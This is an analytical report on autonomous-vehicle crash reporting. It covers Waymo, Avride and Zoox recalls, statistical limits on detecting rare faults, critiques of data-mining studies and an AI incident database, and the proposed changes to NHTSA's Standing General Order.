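Waymo counted only seven crashes involving gates or chains in NHTSA's May 23 letter, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). All seven must have come from SGO reports, because the utility-pole crash was the only one on the list from another source. Waymo then told NHTSA about nine more, which happened between February and December 2024. It's unclear from the recall report whether Waymo had also filed SGO reports on those nine. Some may not have needed one, since gates and chains often close off private property, where the order doesn't apply.

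At least seven of the 16 known collisions therefore reached NHTSA through the SGO. The earliest of these happened in December 2022, about 17 months before the investigation opened. None of the 16 injured anyone, which may help explain why the pattern took so long to attract attention.

Waymo says it had identified the problem itself and was already working on updates when NHTSA stepped in. It installed the main fix between November 7 and December 26, 2024, and filed the recall of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. Avride had also made its repair before filing a recall.

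NHTSA's letters to Waymo indicate what the crash reports lack. In the first, NHTSA asked for the exact hardware and software in each car, an explanation of the decisions that led to each incident, and video starting 30 seconds before contact. It also asked for a reconstruction showing the car's planned path and the paths it had predicted for other road users. In the second, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), it asked for mileage by month and place, with supervised and unsupervised miles separated, and for every relevant design change since March 2020.

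NHTSA closed the case in July 2025 without further action, citing its own analysis and two Waymo recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). One of the recalls dealt with the utility-pole crash. By then the investigation had gathered 367 reports, 109 of them about crashes (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*). NHTSA's second letter had widened the search to almost any damaging contact with a stationary object and any likely traffic violation, so the increase from 22 reports doesn't mean that the cars had become worse.

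### How long a fault takes to appear

If a fault causes one reportable crash per 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week should have about five such crashes in three months, over 52 million miles. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week should have about one every 100 weeks, or nearly two years.

Those are averages, and chance matters a lot with numbers this small. If the crashes occur independently and at a steady rate, the probability of seeing none is e^(−m), where m is the expected number. After 100 weeks, the small fleet's expected number of crashes is one, but there is still a 37% chance that it has had none.

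| | 4 million miles a week | 100,000 miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crashes in three months | 5.2 | 0.13 |
| Chance of no crash in three months | 0.6% | 88% |
| Average wait for the first crash | 2.5 weeks | 100 weeks |
| Time needed for a 95% chance of at least one | 7.5 weeks | 5.8 years |

The larger fleet resembles Waymo's, which drove 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or 3.9 million a week. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) on Waymo and school buses put the weekly mileage at about 2 million in October 2025. NHTSA had only one media report of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus, but it inferred from the mileage that other such incidents had probably occurred.

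Even five crashes in three months may be hard to spot. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's data for 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in 50 million miles. At that rate, the five would be among nearly 390 reports, though the 2025 reporting threshold now excludes some minor crashes. Anyone reading the narratives would notice five collisions with chains, but probably not five crashes involving slightly late merges.

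Avride's small fleet had 16 crashes in about five months. NHTSA's summary gives no mileage, but if each of 200 cars drove 1,000 miles a week, the fleet had one of these crashes about every 270,000 miles. That would be nearly 40 times the rate in the example. Crash reports can expose a fault that frequent even in a small fleet, but a rarer fault may not show up until the company has put many more cars on the road.

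The same arithmetic applies to checking a repair. If the fault were still present after an update, the large fleet would have only a 0.6% chance of going three months without another of these crashes, so three months without one would be strong evidence that the update had worked. The same result in the small fleet would be almost no evidence of a repair.

### Changing software and missing details

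The example assumes that the software stays the same, which it rarely does for long. If a company issues a new release every four weeks, the large fleet drives 16 million miles on each one and should have 1.6 such crashes, while the small fleet should have 0.04. A fault that one release introduces and the next removes could easily cause no crashes in the small fleet.

An analyst needs the software version to connect a crash with a release, but companies may withhold it as confidential. The versions they do disclose vary in usefulness. Avride entered "v1.0" in its report on the December truck crash. In a report filed in May 2026, which Platform Aeronaut also reproduces, Avride entered "RC-01-23", the second of the three updates in the recall, so a reader can tell that the car had not yet received the third.

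Waymo entered "5th Generation ADS, Version 10" in a December 2025 report copied by Platform Aeronaut, but its gates-and-chains recall identifies the corrected software by release date, and an outsider can't match that version label to the release date. The date of a crash doesn't settle which software the car was running either, because Waymo took seven weeks to install the gate fix across its fleet and the public federal file gives only the month of a crash. A car that crashed in December 2024 might have been running either the old software or the new.

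Missing speed data is most damaging when the suspected fault is bad braking. Many of California's old forms leave out the speed. Even when a report gives one speed from before the crash, that doesn't show how hard the car braked or whether it had any reason to brake.

Pooling crashes from several companies makes a fault in one fleet even harder to detect. Avride's 16 crashes would make up less than 1% of the 2,450 in Jang's national list. A study limited to driverless operation would exclude all 16, because each car had an operator in it.

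A rising count within one fleet can also mislead. Lin and colleagues warn that it may only reflect more driving, but an analyst who has the reports without the mileage might blame the latest update.

### Clustering 2,703 federal records

Some researchers have used computers to look for patterns across the whole federal file. In December 2025, Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman published *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, which combined clustering with association rule mining. They started with 2,703 records of ADS and Level 2 crashes from 2021 to July 2024 and had 2,380 after cleaning. Each record had 31 fields, including the weather, the road type and the points of contact.

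The team first used K-means clustering, which sorts records into groups of similar records. The method needs a number for every entry, so the team numbered the categories in each field. This creates artificial distances between categories. If Honda is coded as 1, Tesla as 2 and Zoox as 3, a Honda report counts as closer to a Tesla report than to a Zoox one, and a different numbering could produce different clusters.

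The team settled on four clusters, after checking how much each extra one improved the fit:

| Cluster | Main vehicles | Typical circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level 2, mostly Teslas | Highways, with rain, wet roads and frontal damage |
| 1 | Level 4 | City streets; 47% at intersections and 40% with the automated vehicle stopped |
| 2 | Level 2, mostly Teslas | Highways, often with the Tesla's front hitting another vehicle's rear |
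| 3 | Level 2, including Teslas and Hondas | Ordinary road conditions, with many unknown entries |

These clusters mostly reflect where people use each kind of automation and which companies file the reports. Robotaxis drove in cities, while the Level 2 crashes mainly involved Teslas on highways. The main division, between Level 4 and Level 2, is unsurprising because automation level was one of the algorithm's inputs.

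The reporting rules explain some of the rest. Palit and colleagues found that airbags usually deployed in the Level 2 crashes but not in the Level 4 ones. An airbag deployment was one of the few things that made a Level 2 crash reportable, whereas even trivial ADS crashes had to be reported, so this contrast would appear even if the two kinds of vehicle crashed in the same ways.

The team then searched each cluster for association rules of the form "if A, then B", and measured each rule in three ways. Support is the share of records that contain both A and B. Confidence is the share of records with A that also have B. Lift compares that confidence with how common B is overall:

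lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

A lift of 1 means that A and B occur together as often as expected by chance. The team kept the 9,165 rules with at least 5% support, 60% confidence and a lift of 1.2, then interpreted the ten with the highest lift in each cluster.

The strongest rule in the Level 4 cluster, with a confidence of 100% and a lift of 13.26, is that when Zoox reported a crash on a dry road, the vehicle was a Toyota. Toyotas made up about 7.5% of that cluster, and Zoox's test cars in it were Toyotas, so the rule reflects Zoox's choice of test car. Another rule, with 99% confidence, is that when a Tesla crashed in cloudy and rainy weather, the road was wet. Lift measures how strongly two entries on the form are connected, so it can be high even when the connection is obvious or has nothing to do with driving.

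Other rules can be misread more seriously. Palit and colleagues conclude that the automation in Jaguars is "prone to rear-end collisions" because many of the vehicles hit from behind in the Level 4 cluster were Jaguars. But Waymo used Jaguars and filed a large share of the reports. Showing that a vehicle is prone to these collisions requires a rate per mile, and the study has no mileage data. The mileage-based estimate from Teoh and colleagues suggests, if anything, the opposite for Waymo's driverless cars.

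Palit and colleagues also suggest that the 40% of Level 4 vehicles that had stopped before the crash might have had trouble recognizing their surroundings. Some may have, but cars also stop for red lights, and the rules can't distinguish between those cases.

The method would probably have missed both of the faults that NHTSA found. In a cluster of average size, 595 records, a pattern needed about 30 crashes to reach the 5% support threshold. Waymo's seven collisions with gates and chains fell within the study period but were too few, and a fault like Avride's, with 16 crashes, would also have fallen short. Lowering the threshold would produce many more rules, and the team already had 9,165, none of which it had tested on new crashes.

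The data also needed more cleaning. Palit and colleagues removed duplicates by report number, which doesn't catch two companies' separate reports on the same crash. They acknowledge that many entries were unknown and that they didn't examine the narratives in detail, which is where a reader would learn that a "fixed object" was a chain. The study reasonably describes what companies filed, but it isn't evidence of any particular fault in the vehicles.

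### Recurring circumstances and common causes

Crashes that happen in the same circumstances can have different causes. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) sorts NHTSA's 1,493 ADS crashes by what the vehicles were doing and how they collided. Investigators can use such counts to decide where to look. To demonstrate a common cause, they need evidence that the same software error produced the crashes, and preferably proof that correcting the error stops the behavior.

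The Zoox investigation went further in that direction than the other two. In May 2024, after reviewing SGO reports, NHTSA began investigating whether sudden braking by Zoox vehicles had led other road users to run into them. Robotaxis are rear-ended so often that NHTSA couldn't answer this from the reports alone, so it asked Zoox for records of hard braking by the automation, selected by deceleration and other thresholds.

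NHTSA concluded from those records that the Zoox system had contributed to four collisions, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) that closed the case. Each involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Companies had reported three of the four under the SGO, and the fourth wasn't reportable. Zoox admitted in its recall that the software could wrongly anticipate a collision and brake too hard. It also gave NHTSA data showing that an update had resolved the problem. That before-and-after comparison is much better evidence of a common cause than four similar crashes alone.

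The public evidence on the other two faults is thinner. Avride attributes its lane incursions to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the software could make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence", which explains little. Waymo left the cause field blank in its gates-and-chains recall, but elsewhere in the filing it blames either how its system detected the barrier or how the system responded. Those could be two different faults, even though the collisions look alike in a crash report.

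In April 2025, months after every Waymo car had received the gate fix, one collided with a gate arm in Atlanta, according to a report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut. The car had stopped behind another vehicle at the closed gate, and the arm had risen to let that vehicle through. Misjudging a moving arm may be a different problem from driving into a chain, but a simple count of gate collisions would make this crash look like a failure of the fix. Telling the two problems apart would require the car's own logs.

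## Which failures never appear in crash reports?

Waymo's collisions with gates and chains appeared in crash reports, but two later faults led to recalls without any reported collisions. One fault let its cars drive past stopped school buses (3,067 vehicles recalled), and the other let them drive into closed freeway lanes (4,488 vehicles recalled). Because the federal order requires a report only after an impact, either fault could have continued for months without appearing in the federal data. Bus cameras, bystanders' videos and Waymo's own monitoring revealed them.

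### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the bus's lights and stop sign weren't visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

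NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation, PE25013, on October 17. The news also prompted the Austin school district to check footage from its bus cameras, which film vehicles passing the stop arm. The videos showed Waymo cars doing so repeatedly. An assistant chief of the district's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had not reported any of these incidents.

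Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in these events. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car would drive on. The first event Waymo traced to this fault happened on September 22, the date of the Atlanta incident, though Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph rather than stopping. The company approved an urgent fix on October 30 and installed it between November 5 and November 17, according to NHTSA's copy of the recall report.

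On November 5, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that software updates were in place. The district replied on November 20 with a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listing 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district called the updates "clearly not working as intended" and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused.

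The five violations were weaker evidence than the district thought. The last of the 19 violations happened on November 14, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix, so the cars involved may still have had the old software. Waymo's letter had apparently left the district believing the work was complete.

One software release also probably doesn't explain every violation in Austin. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the videos from August 19, about a month before the release was in wide use. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all for events between September 25 and November 14. So at least seven of Austin's 19 violations either drew no citation or fell outside the fault as Waymo defined it.

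On November 24, NHTSA's Tanya Topka emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving during school runs and whether it had a fix (Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on December 2, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed it on December 10 as recall 25E084.

Crash reports could not show how often Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, so NHTSA asked the company. The agency's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, gave separate instructions for video of incidents that "were not reportable under the SGO". It also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The number of encounters is needed to calculate a rate of illegal passes. Without it, nobody can say whether Waymo's cars were worse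 than Austin's human drivers, who account for nearly all of the about 7,000 illegal passes the school district records each year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

### Did the recall work?

On January 12, 2026, about eight weeks after Waymo finished the update, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

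The car stopped and requested help, and a person gave it the wrong answer. This was not the mistake described in the recall, and a software update that makes cars disregard whether they are blocking a bus can't prevent it. An outsider who saw only the bus's video would have counted it as another instance of the old fault.

The NTSB opened its investigation on January 23, after Austin documented 23 illegal passes, according to Education Week (2026). On the same day, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA about the crash that day and filed the report required by the federal order on January 28. The order did not require a report on any of the 23 passes.

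NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, on November 6, 2026, to examine whether Waymo's remedy was adequate in 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the remedy was complete, Reuters reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026).

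Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) also points out. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, so "most" could refer to a dozen or to hundreds.

The cars may have passed buses less often after the fix, even though most of the incidents happened then. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, during which the fleet drove roughly 2 million miles a week, or 18 million in total. Leaving out the summer holidays, the fleet may have driven some 100 million miles between the fix and the query. If the cars had passed one bus per million miles before the fix and one per 5 million afterwards, there would have been 18 incidents before and 20 after, despite an 80% drop in the rate. That drop would still be a poor result for a recall meant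 to remove the behavior, and NHTSA has good reason to ask what caused the later incidents.

Waymo's reply has limits too. A citation requires a camera or a police officer, so a fleet can pass buses that have no cameras and receive no citations. The schools were also closed for part of the period. But NHTSA and Waymo could both be right if most of the later incidents happened between November and March.

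### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar problem on freeways in 2026, when its cars drove into construction zones before and after a recall. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars in the Phoenix area passed ramp-closure signs and entered closed zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure.

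Waymo's internal safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix events on April 20, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, and the company decided on June 8 to issue a recall. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible reasons the cars entered freeway construction zones: they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or they failed to recognize the construction zone. Waymo began updating the software on June 16 and returned to freeways on June 25, according to a public copy of the recall data, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

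Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the cars entered closed lanes again in the fall, with eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. That week, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another came up behind a traffic break, in which police cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. It moved onto the shoulder, apparently to get past, before the police blocked its way. A video of this spread widely online.

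The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The restriction applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed out that the DMV had already imposed restrictions after the May incidents. The new restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

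Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. The other affected areas were Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order has no force (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California.

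On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles. The first, 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo reported no related collisions or injuries. The second concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on November 6. As of November 30, it had no permanent fix for the closed-lane problem and was keeping its cars off freeways instead.

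The hand-signal fault may appear in the federal crash file, but the closed-lane fault would not. Waymo's safety hub wouldn't show it either, because the hub counts only collisions and leaves out freeways. California's new reports would include a commercial robotaxi that enters a closed lane and drives out again only if a police officer saw it and issued a notice. The public knows the number of incidents because Waymo had to describe them in its recall filings.

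It isn't clear whether the spring and fall incidents had the same cause. Waymo attributes the fall incidents to "unusual circumstances", which could mean that the June update missed some kinds of closure or that another part of the software was at fault. Outsiders have no crash reports to compare, and such reports might not have settled the question anyway.

### The San Francisco power cut

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars failed by stopping instead of driving on. The California State Assembly's overview records 1,593 long stops, and emergency dispatchers had to call Waymo repeatedly to get cars moved.

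Crash rates are a poor measure of robotaxis stalling in traffic. A power cut that darkens traffic signals can stall every robotaxi in the city at once, whereas a human driver confused by a dark signal blocks one lane. If a stalled car delayed a fire engine, the harm would occur at the fire, and no record of vehicle crashes would link it to the car.

Dispatchers knew about the problem as it happened, and their calls are some of the best evidence of how it affected emergency services. California's new immobilization reports would leave out any car that started moving again by itself, so a repeat of that night could produce far fewer reports than stops.

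### How quickly people noticed

| Failure | First known to notice | Where the evidence was | Time to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses, 2025 | Waymo's monitoring; in public, the Atlanta media | Bus video, citations, recall report | 25 days from first traced event to federal investigation |
| Construction zones, spring 2026 | Waymo's safety committee | Recall report, passengers' accounts | 9 days from first listed event to internal review, 58 to recall decision |
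| Closed lanes, fall 2026 | Unclear for the early events | Recall report, DMV restriction, online video | 41 days from first listed event to DMV restriction |
| Power-cut stalls, 2025 | People on the street and emergency dispatchers | Dispatch calls, Assembly overview | The same night |

These failures were discovered faster than the problem behind Waymo's collisions with gates and chains, the earliest of which was in the federal file about 17 months before NHTSA opened an investigation. Reporting a crash evidently does not ensure that a fault is recognized quickly, though crash reports did lead NHTSA to the fault in Avride's much smaller fleet.

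The short times are a misleading guide to crash-free failures in general, because they come only from failures that someone noticed. School buses in Austin have cameras pointed at passing traffic, and construction zones are full of workers. A car that rolls through a stop sign on an empty street at night may have no witness, and the only record would be in the company's logs. Nobody outside the company can estimate how many such faults exist.

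The starting dates also depend on Waymo's own account, since the company supplied both the "first known event" in the school-bus recall and the list of construction-zone incidents. If it missed earlier incidents, recognition took longer than the table shows.

### Do press-based databases fill the gap?

NHTSA's school-bus investigation began with a media report, so a database of news reports may be a good place to look for failures that didn't cause a crash. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving artificial intelligence that contributors assemble largely from news stories. By October 2025, it held 1,200 incidents of all kinds.

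Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how well it tracks autonomous-vehicle risk. They took its 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, which drew on 565 media reports, and compared the monthly counts with the collisions that companies reported to the California DMV. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions. (The study gives the period of overlap as January 2019 to February 2025 and calls it 85 months, but those dates span only 74, so it's uncertain exactly which months the results cover.)

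The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At that level, one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. News often lags behind events, but shifting the series by two months raised the correlation only to 0.199, and no shift of up to six months gave a statistically significant correlation.

The team also used the level and trend of each series to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

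kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Complete agreement was impossible here because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months. Those months were classified as "no evidenced occurrence", a phase the DMV series was never in, so the two could have agreed in at most 46% of months.

The sources disagree partly because they record different things. Suppose companies report 15 minor bumps to the DMV in March, and the press covers none of them. In April they report three, and the press covers a video of a robotaxi passing a school bus. The DMV count falls from 15 to 3 while the press count rises from 0 to 1, and both counts are correct.

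The database and the DMV reports also cover different places and vehicles. The database extends beyond California and includes Teslas under human supervision, which Abraham and colleagues exclude only in a later part of the study. They treat the DMV reports as "ground truth", the standard for judging the database. The reports are too incomplete for that, because companies didn't have to report collisions of deployed robotaxis to the DMV during those years, so a serious crash could make national news without producing a mandatory state report.

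The low correlation is good evidence that counts of news incidents can't replace collision counts. It is much weaker evidence about whether the press catches failures that cause no collision, because the DMV's collision reports don't contain those failures. A better test would take recalls, such as the school-bus and closed-lane ones, and check whether the database had an entry before the company or NHTSA acted.

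Even a database that passed that test couldn't show how often a failure happens. Journalists reported Austin's 19 violations because the district had counted them, and a city without bus cameras might have had just as many without any news coverage. Reports can also be slow, arriving an average of 170 days after the event, though a few very late entries may account for much of that delay.

Reading the stories is more useful than counting them. Abraham and colleagues used individual entries to identify Waymo's early testing in California, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal after the October 2023 crash. They argue that a panel of experts could use the database this way where no mandatory reports exist. Their example is encouraging but not a strict test, since anyone who follows the industry already knew that Cruise had withdrawn.

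## What reporting changes would close the gaps, and who objects?

Changes to the Standing General Order could close most of the gaps in the public data, including some that news coverage can't fill. When NHTSA sought to renew its approval to collect the reports in spring 2026, it received 14 comments from 11 commenters, including the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, consumer advocates, state officials and a car industry trade association. Most supported renewal but also wanted changes, none of which NHTSA made.

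### Mileage by month and place

The Insurance Institute asked NHTSA to make every fleet report its mileage monthly, by location. Teoh and colleagues, whose study led to the institute's requests, would also have fleets report driverless miles separately from miles with a human supervisor. Outsiders could then calculate crash rates for Zoox and Avride as well as Waymo, without mixing in test driving.

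Virginia's transportation department, VDOT (2026), made a similar request but limited it to commercial ADS operators. These operators own their cars and already track mileage, so the department expects the request to create little extra work. A carmaker may know much less about how its customers drive. VDOT also wants hours of operation and, where feasible, a breakdown by type of road.

*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues for the 28th Enhanced Safety of Vehicles conference, uses an example from San Francisco to show why crash comparisons should account for where a fleet drives. One fleet did its early testing in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After it began commercial service, it drove more in dense districts, and the human crash rate for the places it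 drove was over 30% above the county average. Comparing the fleet with the county average would therefore have overstated its safety during early testing and understated it later.

The paper recommends that developers publish mileage whether or not the law requires it. They could protect privacy by publishing totals for small areas instead of GPS trails. All five authors work for Waymo, which already publishes such totals and would benefit if its rivals had to publish them too. But the Insurance Institute and Virginia, which have no fleet to promote, want much the same data.

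Scanlon and colleagues also doubt that researchers can measure exposure by using one type of crash instead of mileage, as Jang did with rear-end crashes. The method needs a type of crash that the technology doesn't affect, which is hard to find when the technology does all the driving.

### Records that researchers can use

The Insurance Institute wants researchers to be able to download the federal file, run a program and get usable results, as they can with NHTSA's other crash databases. Its main proposals are:

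| Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Several reports on one crash | Mark the most complete and recent report as the primary record |
| Missing or inconsistent incident numbers | Give each crash one permanent number, whichever companies report it |
| Injury levels that may not match police data | Use the police's KABCO scale, from K (killed) to O (no injury) |
| Crash types that researchers must work out from narratives | Use the codes in NHTSA's other databases |
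| Vague phrases such as "minor damage" | Add codes for a scratched bumper, a damaged sensor and so on |
| Doubt about who was driving at impact | Record the automation level just before impact, and separate remote driving from remote advice |
| Wholly redacted narratives | Prohibit them |

The new damage and driver codes would probably help most. A code for a damaged sensor, for example, would help show whether a robotaxi was towed because of a hard crash or a light knock. Marking a primary record matters less for recent crashes, because the 2025 amendment removed most duplicate filings. Jang also found that the incident numbers already link most reports from different companies, so they work better than the institute's proposal suggests.

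Consumer Reports (2026) argued that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential, though it accepted that some technical data are trade secrets. VDOT pointed out that withholding a narrative can also make other fields useless, because companies often enter "other (see narrative)" in them. It asked NHTSA to give states unredacted reports, with the exact date and place. States could then match them with police reports and look for crashes that companies did not report.

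### Crashes and failures that go unreported

Consumer Reports also objects that a carmaker can avoid reporting Level 2 crashes by not collecting the data that would reveal them. The group cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford received data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not designed the data programs to transmit crash information. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from federal investigators. Under the group's proposal, a company that is technically able to monitor its cars would have to find and report their crashes.

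State officials want companies to resume reporting the minor crashes they have been allowed to omit since June 2025. AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) argue that a pattern of trivial crashes can be the first sign of a defect. Companies must still report a minor crash if the damage exceeds $1,000 or if the ADS vehicle was alone or did the striking. The association thought both conditions had to be met, so it overstated how much the rules had narrowed.

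VDOT cited a 2021 study in which other vehicles hit automated ones from behind at five times the national rate. That finding may not apply to today's largest fleet, since Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's driverless cars are hit from behind at a rate 40% below that of human drivers. But a smaller fleet could still be hit unusually often, and the federal data would now miss the mildest of these crashes.

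The Insurance Institute would instead require full reports only for crashes that human drivers would normally report to police. It suggests a shorter procedure for minor crashes if NHTSA wants data on them for its defect work. This compromise could also satisfy the states.

The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT, 2026) suggested that reporting of failures without a crash give priority to incidents that stop traffic, delay emergency services, buses or trains, or require someone to move the vehicle. Such a rule could cover a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance and then drives off by itself, a case that California's new immobilization reports leave out. TxDOT also asked how NHTSA assesses vehicles that break traffic rules, such as by passing a school bus's stop arm, but did not propose a report for each violation. NHTSA rejected near-miss reports because they would add to companies' work.

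### What the RAVE checklist requires of researchers

Researchers can make unfair comparisons even with good data. The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), published in 2025, sets out how to avoid this. It covers a study's quality, transparency and interpretation of results. Its authors include Waymo staff, Teoh and Kidd of the Insurance Institute, academics and insurers.

Scanlon and colleagues single out two of its requirements. Researchers must compare the same kind of outcome, such as airbag crashes with airbag crashes, and the same kind of driving, including where and when it took place.

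The checklist also includes a warning against mismatched units. A three-vehicle collision that kills two people counts as one crash, two deaths or three crashed vehicles, depending on the statistic. The right unit is the crashed vehicle, as in Waymo's benchmark, so for fatal crashes the human rate should count vehicles involved per mile, not deaths per mile.

Scanlon and colleagues add that companies and evaluators should publish their human benchmarks before a fleet has driven far. Experts can then criticize the method before anyone knows whether it favors the company. Researchers should also choose their study period in advance, so that they can't try several and report the one with the best results.

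Each choice of period has a drawback. All-time totals, which Waymo's hub uses, provide the most data but can hide a recent change. Data from a single software version may not cover enough miles. A rolling window, such as a fleet's latest 50 million miles, is a compromise. The paper recommends publishing results for several periods.

### Why NHTSA kept the order unchanged

NHTSA said most of the proposals would change the scope and nature of the order, which it did not intend to do in a renewal. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, suppliers and autonomous-vehicle developers, opposed continuing the order in its current form, but NHTSA rejected that objection as well.

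| Request | Who made it | NHTSA's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mileage reports | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, VDOT | They would change the program's focus, and investigators can already request mileage |
| Records better suited to research | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Research isn't the main purpose, but NHTSA will consider better ways to publish the data |
| Unredacted reports for states | VDOT | Federal law prohibits sharing them |
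| A duty to use available vehicle data to find crashes | Consumer Reports | "Notice" already covers information from any source |
| No reports on Level 2 systems | Alliance for Automotive Innovation | These reports have informed many investigations |
| A window of 5 seconds before the crash, not 30 | Alliance for Automotive Innovation | Thirty seconds allows for handovers and confusion about who is driving |
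| Five business days to report, not five calendar days | Alliance for Automotive Innovation | Companies can file before a weekend |

The reply about notice doesn't address Consumer Reports' complaint that Ford's cars had sent the company no information about the crashes. The reply about redactions is stronger, because NHTSA must follow confidentiality law. But the agency decides whether each confidentiality claim is justified, and it could reject more of them.

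### Would the changes cost too much?

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) estimates that complying with the order takes companies 19,208 hours a year, worth about $2.4 million. This assumes 9,574 reports at roughly two hours and $253 each. The average across 110 companies is about $22,000 a year.

The estimate is rough. The document says in one place that the saving from the previous version is 30,220.5 hours, but the two totals, 31,319 and 19,208, differ by 12,111. TxDOT also thinks two hours may be too little for small companies.

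The forecast number of reports looks high for now. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), companies reported 517 ADS crashes and 787 Level 2 crashes from mid-June to the end of 2025. At that pace, they would report about 950 ADS crashes and 1,440 Level 2 crashes in a full year, compared with forecasts of 5,425 and 3,704. Filing those reports would cost about $600,000. Growing fleets will probably close part of the gap.

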